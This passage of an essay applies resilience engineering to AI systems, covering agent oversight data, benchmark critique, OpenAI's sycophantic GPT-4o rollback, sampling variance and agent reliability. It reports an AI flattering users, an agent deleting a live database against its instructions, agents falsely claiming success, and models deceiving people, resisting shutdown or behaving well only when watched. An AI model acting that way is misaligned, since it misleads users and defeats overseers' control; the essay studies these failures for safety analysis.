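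This is a reasonable interpretation, but the same figures would appear if people became more careless and took on harder tasks. Those who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks and the default settings could explain some of the pattern. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and count the mistakes that remain in the finished code.

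A raw count of interruptions is hard to interpret because users interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to supply missing technical information or a correction, 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent were because the user already had enough help. If those shares hold for experienced users, they supply missing information or a correction in about 3 turns out of 100.

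Claude Code also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An organisation could remove some of the ordinary obstacles that make it stop. In 12 percent of stops Claude needed a password or other access, and in 13 percent the request was vague. A manager who learned that agents kept stopping for the same missing password could provide it, or decide that they should not have it.

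Of the individual actions in the sample, 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67 percent) than on simple ones (87 percent). Claude made these estimates. Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower. Privacy rules prevent staff from reading the underlying records to correct them.

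Under the test for drift from the earlier discussion of adaptations, a programmer who turns off approvals should ask which danger the approvals controlled and what controls it now. If the agent works on a copy of the code that she will review before release, her review does, but if it can delete customers' records, probably nothing does. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, but telling these two cases apart would require information about what each agent could access.

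### Specifications, test scores and actual use

Shorrock's varieties of work fit AI systems fairly well. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, is work-as-prescribed. Test scores belong with work-as-imagined because they measure how a model handles situations that test writers thought of. Traces are the best available record of work-as-done.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standard safety tests. Of these, 170 checked only for known risks using predetermined prompts, and just two looked for unforeseen risks. The review also found that 166 relied on pass or fail rates, which treat a rude reply and a dangerous one alike.

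Their proposed correction combines a test score with actual use. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse in a test by how common that kind of request is in practice:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The table applies this to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The shares come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The last column is calculated from the formula. The paper gives different results for the last two rows, apparently by mistake.

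| Type of request | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real requests | Expected failures to refuse, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

On the test, the model looks slightly better at refusing sexual content than violence. In use, it would fail to refuse sexual content about six times as often as violence. The estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test's, and it ignores severity. One failure to refuse a request about self-harm may matter more than writing a thousand explicit stories.

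Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 on nurses in 11 Thai clinics who were using a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. The system had performed about as well as specialists in earlier tests, but in the clinics it rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because many nurses had to take them in rooms they could not darken. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. In FRAM's terms, a dark room is a precondition for a usable photograph. An analyst who mapped the nurses' work beforehand would have found out which clinics lacked one.

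Using a system differently from its instructions can also be fatal. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a driver who died in 2016 when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. Tesla's guidance told drivers to stay engaged with their hands on the wheel, but American accident investigators found that the car's design allowed long periods of disengagement. Drivers had presumably been letting go of the wheel on many journeys that ended safely, and recordings of those journeys could have revealed the habit before anyone died.

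### The four abilities in OpenAI's April 2025 rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's first explanation of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon found the update sycophantic, meaning it told them what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, gives enough detail to assess the company on each of Hollnagel's four abilities.

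OpenAI was best at responding. It finished the release on a Friday and monitored early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few organisations can reverse a change so completely. A hospital, for example, can't restore its previous staff and habits in a day after a reorganisation. However, the rollback couldn't undo the advice that users had already received.

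Monitoring before the release had failed to catch the sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Managers had to weigh this vague warning against the favourable results, and they released the model, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

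The numbers were misleading because users' approval affected both training and testing. OpenAI trains a model by rating its replies with several reward signals and making highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial before release also measured these ratings, among other things. The second nurse on the antibiotic ward had the same problem when she checked a wrong dose against the wrong order.

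Suppose 1,000 people in a trial ask ChatGPT about their plans, and 100 of the plans are bad. A candid model and a flattering model each please 810 of the 900 people with good plans. Of the 100 people with bad plans, the candid model pleases 40 and the flattering model pleases 90. The candid model gets 85 percent approval and the flattering model gets 90 percent, although the flattering model misled all 100 people with bad plans.

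The update is also a fair example of an emergent outcome. Its changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the model's information was, had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the Model Spec discouraged it, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but none of this had led to a test that could stop a release. OpenAI had also underestimated how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it said had been less common a year earlier. Regular studies of how people use a model are well suited to finding such a change, because an operator can see a new kind of conversation becoming more common before anyone complains about it.

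In the May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add tests for sycophancy. It reported sycophancy scores when it released GPT-5 that August, so it kept at least the last of these promises.

A Safety-II analyst would also ask about earlier updates. If testers had often felt uneasy about versions that turned out well, managers had some reason to discount their doubts. Managers may also have overruled good warnings before without bad results. OpenAI can find out only by recording testers' doubts about every release, including the successful ones.

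The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first post thin but compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down (Willison, 2025). Postmortems are a useful practice for AI companies to adopt, but they too begin with a failure.

### Other meanings of resilience in AI safety

OpenAI's recovery was an example of rebound, the first of Woods's four meanings of resilience. Writers on AI use "resilience" in several other ways.

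Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, come closest to Hollnagel because they treat resilience as a capacity of people, groups and organisations. They want workplaces to record near misses, recovery times and when staff overrule an AI system, as well as output. Reviewing the overrides would show whether staff are correcting the model or struggling with a badly designed tool. They acknowledge that most studies of people working with AI measure performance or reliance, not resilience. The research they cite on workplace resilience training found small benefits, about a fifth of a standard deviation on average and less than a tenth at later follow-up.

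*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the AI system itself resilient. The system would resist known threats and recover from unforeseen ones by learning continually from simulated attacks and real experience, as an immune system does. The proposal is untested. It would also make normal operation harder to study, because the system would have changed since last month's traces were recorded.

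*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is about AI systems that have escaped human control. In that paper, resilience means strengthening infrastructure and institutions so that people could contain such a system and survive the measures needed to do it, for example by installing physical shut-off controls for power supplies and protecting the food supply. Most of this is what Woods calls robustness.

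Other writers apply Leveson's system safety to AI and find the word less useful. Dobbe recommends starting from hazards and designing constraints on the whole system, including the people and institutions around the model. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that a model's good scores do not make a system safe, because accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification. They also warn that some popular safety measures, including monitoring after release, can shift responsibility onto front-line developers and customers. This applies to the accountant, who can refuse to let an agent send an email but can't redesign the agent.

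### Where ordinary use gives little warning

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so their corrections are a fairly good guide to an agent's errors. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays less accurately when they received wrong advice, whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. In a trace, a physician who accepts wrong advice looks the same as one who accepts good advice. Operators should pay independent specialists to review a random sample of such cases before treating acceptance as success.

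Privacy limits what anyone can study. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations and found that private details can leak through layered protections like Clio's. They dispute that the privacy audit of Anthropic's 2026 pilot rules this out. Stronger protection usually leaves less of the detail that safety analysts need.

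Filtering out small groups also hides rare problems. Suppose a tool discards any group with fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 1 million, a problem has to occur in at least one conversation in 20,000 to appear, and in a sample of 250,000, one in 5,000. Even with the larger sample, a service with 10 million conversations a day could have just under 500 cases of a problem every day without the tool showing it. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is unsuited to finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

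The number of conversations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nurses have different habits, so one nurse's mistaken belief harms a limited number of patients. But millions of people use the same version of a model, so a flaw in it reaches them all in the same week, as happened to ChatGPT's users. A model's long clean record is therefore closer to a long record for one worker, and it applies only to that version. By the 3/n rule, a million conversations without a certain failure exclude rates above about 3 in a million, but only while the model and its uses stay the same. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT.

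A model may also behave differently when its input resembles a test. Traces help because they come from real use. With users' permission, an operator can rerun ordinary past requests as tests and compare the results with what happened the first time. But this comparison would not expose a model that behaves well whenever someone might read the record, and Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which models have deceived people or resisted being shut down. Analysts can also struggle to tell tests from real use. In Anthropic's 2026 study, the riskiest group of actions involved building hidden ways to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many of these cases were security tests but can't confirm this from the records.

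Some catastrophes may have no precursor in ordinary use. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, for example when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them, from cases in which an AI system works against its operators. Accidental loss of control could well leave signs in the traces, such as longer unsupervised runs and fewer refusals, but a system working against its operators would have reason to avoid leaving any. Leveson's example of the aircraft at Warsaw shows that a danger can also stay hidden without deception, until the conditions that bring it out occur.

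For these dangers, an operator has to begin with the losses it cannot accept and work backwards to their possible causes. An agent with access to a company's customer records might complete 100,000 jobs without deleting a record. The company would learn more about the danger by asking which instructions or errors could lead to a deletion than by studying those jobs. It could remove most of the danger by giving the agent a read-only copy.

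## When variation in AI output helps and when it endangers

Language models often give different answers to the same input, so an AI agent that has finished 100,000 jobs without deleting a customer's record may still delete one tomorrow, even if it receives the same instruction as today. Safety-II writers defend variation in human work because people mostly vary what they do to suit the conditions. Whether that defence extends to AI systems depends on why their output varies.

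### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

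Suppose an agent has written "To clear this folder, I will first", and only three tokens can follow. "Ask" scores 2, "check" scores 1 and "delete" scores 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "ask" is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5 percent.

| Temperature | "ask" | "check" | "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

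Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to pick the token with the highest score, and at zero the software always picks it. This makes an agent safer only if the model already gives the safe choice the highest score. If "delete" scored 2, "ask" scored 0 and a third option scored 1, halving the temperature from 1 would raise the chance of deletion from 66.5 to 86.7 percent.

Operators can also remove the least likely tokens. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic says it considers only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 99 or 99.9 percent. At a temperature of 1, all three tokens in the example would remain, because "ask" and "check" together reach only 91 percent. At 0.25, those two reach 99.97 percent, so "delete" would be removed.

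Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave an openly available Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

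The cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking.

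When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the improved version of their software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent in another program for running models. That program also lets users fix the random draws, so they can repeat a reply exactly at higher temperatures.

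Neither the random draw nor the rounding is related to what the user needs. On the antibiotic ward, by contrast, nurses postponed a check because the handover had left nobody free to do it. A busy server can also change an agent's reply, but other people's requests are no reason to answer this user differently. Repeatable replies would help investigators reproduce a failure but would not prevent it, since an agent could delete the wrong folder every time.

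### Separating adjustment from chance

Some of a model's variation resembles human adjustment. A model may explain a tax rule differently to an accountant and a schoolchild because their questions differ. To separate such adjustment from chance, researchers can give a model the same case many times. They cannot do this with people, since nurses, for example, cannot repeat the same afternoon.

Statisticians divide the total variance of an outcome Y into two parts:

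Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(Y | C)]

The variance between conditions, Var(E[Y | C]), measures how much the average outcome Y changes when the conditions C change. The variance within a condition, E[Var(Y | C)], measures how much the outcome still varies when the conditions stay the same.

Suppose two agents can ask permission before deleting files, and half of the deletions they consider are risky. Agent A asks in 90 percent of risky cases and 10 percent of harmless ones, while agent B asks in 50 percent of both. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p). Both agents ask half the time overall, so each has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

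| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between conditions | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance within a condition | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unapproved deletions per 1,000 risky cases | 100 | 500 |

The 0.4 is the distance between each of A's rates and its average of 0.5. Most of A's variation is a response to risk, while all of B's is chance. An operator who counted only how often each one asked would think the agents behaved alike.

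Variance between conditions is not always good. An agent that asked before 10 percent of risky deletions and 90 percent of harmless ones would also have a between-condition variance of 0.16, but would be more dangerous than B. Someone still has to decide which deletions are risky, just as someone has to find the safe limits of a nurse's adjustments.

The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a condition. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects models, separates variance due to a question's difficulty, its wording, and differences between runs. Suppose half of the requests to agent A say "delete" and half say "tidy up". In risky cases, A always asks after "delete" but only 80 percent of the time after "tidy up". In harmless cases, it asks 20 percent of the time after "delete" and never after "tidy up". The overall rates are still 90 and 10 percent. The variance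 of 0.09 within conditions now splits into 0.01 for wording and 0.08 for chance. Although wording accounts for little of the variance, every unapproved risky deletion follows "tidy up". An operator looking for danger should therefore examine the failures as well as the shares of variance.

Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how much of the variance in output came from the prompt, the choice of model, and repeated sampling from one model. For originality, the prompt explained 36 percent of the variance, the choice of model 41 percent, and repeated sampling 11 percent. For quantity, the figures were 4, 51 and 34 percent. A researcher who runs each prompt once could therefore mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt, especially when counting ideas.

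Testers have to divide their effort between new cases and repeated runs. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the variance of an average over N prompts with M replies to each:

variance of the average = between-prompt variance / N + within-prompt variance / (N × M)

Suppose a tester can run agent A only 100 times. If she runs 100 different cases once each, the variance of her estimate of how often A asks is 0.0025, so the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. If she runs 10 cases 10 times each, the variance is 0.0169 and the typical error is 13 points. But running each case only once cannot show how much A varies on the same case, so she should repeat at least some cases.

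### Drawing many answers and keeping the good ones

Random variation helps when searching for a solution. Suppose a model writes a correct program one time in five. If a programmer asks for ten versions, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. She would gain nothing from asking again if the model wrote the same program every time.

She also needs a way to recognise the correct version. Suppose her automatic tests accept every correct program but also 10 percent of the incorrect ones, and she takes the first version that passes. Out of 100 versions, about 20 correct ones and 8 incorrect ones pass. So a version that passes is correct only 71 percent of the time (20 / 28), and asking for more versions can't raise her success rate above that. If the tests accepted only 1 percent of incorrect programs, the limit would be 96 percent. Once she has ten versions, better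 tests will help her much more than extra versions.

Choosing among several AI answers does harm when the checker rates bad answers higher than good ones. Suppose 10 percent of a model's replies flatter the user, and software generates ten replies and picks the one users would rate highest. If users always prefer flattery, about 65 percent of the chosen replies will be flattering (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The ratings that favoured agreeable answers in OpenAI's sycophantic update would be a poor checker for this reason.

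Where there is no checker, an operator can ask the model the same question several times and take a majority vote. If the question has two possible answers and the model is right 70 percent of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 84 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time, so voting makes errors more likely.

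Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related method on difficult science questions. They averaged the probabilities that OpenAI's o4-mini gave to each answer over up to 32 attempts. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as theory predicts, but the model's consistent errors stayed the same. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, contains an example of such errors in one group of tasks, where agents performed poorly however often they tried. Of the 13 agents, 11 got no task fully right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11 percent of the tasks.

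Evolutionary search repeats the selection many times. Software scores a set of candidate solutions, keeps the best, has a model write variations on them, and scores those. If one variation in 100 is an improvement, a round of 100 variations has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one improvement. The operator needs a score that takes little computation and is hard to cheat. Each round builds on the previous winners, so a candidate that exploits a loophole in the score can become the ancestor of all the later ones.

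### How rare failures become likely

The same arithmetic applies to harmful events. If a fault has a probability of 1 in 100,000 on each run, its chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63 percent.

| Runs | Chance of at least one fault | Expected number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
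| 1 million | 99.995% | 10 |

Variation in AI output helps a programmer who can compare several versions and discard the bad ones, but it is dangerous when an agent may act before anyone checks its output. If an agent makes a fault once in every 100,000 runs, a company that tests it 1,000 times has a 99 percent chance of seeing no fault. If customers then run it a million times a day, they will meet about ten faults daily.

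The calculation assumes that every run is equally dangerous. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimated a separate probability for each query (each message to the model). For n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A query that produced a safe reply may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimated these chances by sampling the same query many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model would write a particular harmful sentence. They then used the riskiest queries in the test to forecast how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

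Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by a roughly constant factor, and the forecast assumes that this pattern will continue. In the invented example below, the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third.

| Queries | Exponent | Highest probability | Source |
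|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest queries instead of using two points. Jones and colleagues tested it on queries that asked older Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 percent of the forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the harmful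 text.

These forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, and the larger sets contained the same kinds of queries. Real users bring new kinds of request, and people who want dangerous instructions change their approach when one fails. The forecasts are also sensitive to chance, because they depend on ten queries. Even so, the method can estimate how likely a model was to fail on a query it handled well, whereas nobody observing a ward can measure how likely a nurse was to pick up the wrong syringe when she picked up the right one. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest such probability while a model is in use, which would give an operator a leading indicator in Hollnagel's sense.

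The number from an ordinary safety test supports much weaker conclusions. Yu and colleagues recommend calling it an observed frequency instead of a probability, because most tests report no margin of error and do not allow for changes in how people use the model.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite the incident in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* as an example of a capable agent that failed in use. They propose twelve measures of reliability and apply them to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability.

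One of their measures is outcome consistency. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, it equals (2p − 1)², which is 1 minus the run-to-run variance divided by its largest possible value, 0.25. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, so the measure means little without the success rate.

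An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Suppose one agent always solves the same eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two, while another solves each task 80 percent of the time. Both average 80 percent, but the first solves 80 percent of the tasks five times in a row, and the second is expected to do so for only 33 percent (0.8⁵). A user who can't reliably check the results is better off with the first agent, because she can learn which two tasks not to give it. If she can check each result and try again, the second agent is better, since it will solve almost any task within five attempts (1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97 percent), while the first will still solve only 80 percent of them.

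*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs each task several times and sorts the tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times on each of 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, scores moved between bands (pass, partial or fail) on 18 to 46 percent of the tasks. The researchers also checked whether the benchmark's own grader reproduced the recorded result, whether the agent had done the work behind its answer, and whether it had falsely claimed success. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes were stable and passed all three checks. On a second benchmark 42 percent of 180 passes did, and instability was the main reason the rest did not.

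Agents differ in which tasks they perform unreliably. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on tasks labelled "C-stop" and steadier on those labelled "A-go", while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern. An operator who knows only that an agent is "80 percent reliable" doesn't know which tasks to monitor most closely.

### Whether longer tasks make failures less coherent

Hägele and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied what kind of mistakes models make as tasks get longer. They divided error into two parts:

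error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, and on programming tasks, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Long tasks also tend to be hard, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

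The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, and that trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise without the model becoming more erratic. If bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent while total error falls to a quarter of its earlier level.

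Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their data support the expectation of accidents better than the claim that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. They believe that training had not aimed at a wrong target for any of their tasks, and they acknowledge that where it has, bias could dominate the error as models improve. An AI system that had learned a harmful goal could be very consistent, and these experiments provide little evidence about how likely that is.

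Their results do affect how to investigate an agent's mistake. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder at step 40. An investigator who reads the trace may find an odd sentence at step 12 and treat it as the cause, although the same sentence might appear in many runs that end well. She could instead rerun the job 100 times on a copy of the files. If the agent deletes the folder every time, something in the instructions or the model leads it to do so. If it deletes the folder twice, she can compare the two failures with the 98 successes, as Safety-II writers want investigators to do.

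### Three bugs that looked like ordinary variation

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Some users always complain, and Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults in the software that runs its models.

On 5 August, one fault began sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made the problem worse, and at its peak, during one hour on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a bad experience all day while others noticed nothing.

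Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious errors appeared in code. The last fault involved a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

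A hypothetical calculation shows how the routing fault could stay hidden. Suppose users dislike 5 percent of normal replies and 15 percent of misrouted ones. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the overall dislike rate rises from 5 to 5.08 percent. By the formula used earlier for the size of a trial, Anthropic would need about 1.2 million rated replies from before the fault and as many from after it to detect that change reliably. With 16 percent misrouted, the rate rises to 6.6 percent, and about 3,300 replies from each period are enough. If analysts had compared the two types of server instead, they would have needed only about 140 replies from each.

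The difference between servers looked like chance to anyone who did not record the server. Variance within a condition always includes the effects of unrecorded conditions. For example, the variation in replies at a temperature of zero looked random until researchers considered the batch size. Operators should therefore be slow to dismiss variation as the ordinary randomness of a language model.

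Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, much as the second nurse's check kept wrong syringes from harming anyone. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. One of the faults had also been hidden by a workaround, which engineers added in December 2024 after noticing that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. In August they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper bug in the shortcut.

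Anthropic has since replaced the shortcut with an exact method, developed more sensitive tests, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because descriptions of specific changes had helped it isolate the faults.

### Constraining, filtering and permitting variation

Operators should constrain an agent when it could do serious harm that nobody can undo. Lowering the temperature is not enough, because the model will still make its consistent errors, and its own caution may fail once in 100,000 runs. The limit has to be outside the model, for example in software that blocks deletions until a person approves them.

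Such a limit can also produce needless requests for approval. In 1,000 risky and 1,000 harmless deletions, agent A asks for approval 1,000 times. Requiring it to always ask would prevent the 100 unapproved risky deletions, but would also add 900 requests about harmless files. Users who receive many needless requests may start approving them without reading. The operator could apply the rule only to folders that hold customers' data, or the software could keep deleted files for 30 days so that mistaken deletions can be undone.

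Filtering suits work that people can check and discard before it has any effect, such as a program that must pass its tests. Hägele and colleagues note that combining several attempts is impractical when an agent acts in the world, because its actions usually can't be undone between attempts. An agent can avoid this problem for software by working on a copy of the files, but it can't take back emails it has already sent. The checker should also have different weaknesses from the model. Studies that Hägele and colleagues cite suggest that the errors of larger models are becoming more alike, so a second model may accept the first model's mistakes.

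Operators can permit variation when every likely result is acceptable, as when a user wants twenty names for a boat. They can also let an agent take different routes to a correct answer if each route stays within safe limits. Rabanser and colleagues score agents on whether they take similar steps each time, because varied steps make audits harder, but suggest leaving this score out for open-ended creative work. They also keep safety out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still average well.

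The same agent may need all three treatments in one job. It could suggest several ways to reorganise a customer database, try them on a copy where tests reject the faulty ones, and then wait for approval before changing the real database. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers set minimum acceptable results before running an agent, and consider more runs where results vary or mistakes would be more serious. It also recommends recording any prohibited actions that the agent attempts but the controls block. If the operator stops counting blocked deletions, a later engineer may see a clean record, decide the approval rule is unnecessary and remove it, as Anthropic's engineers did with their workaround.
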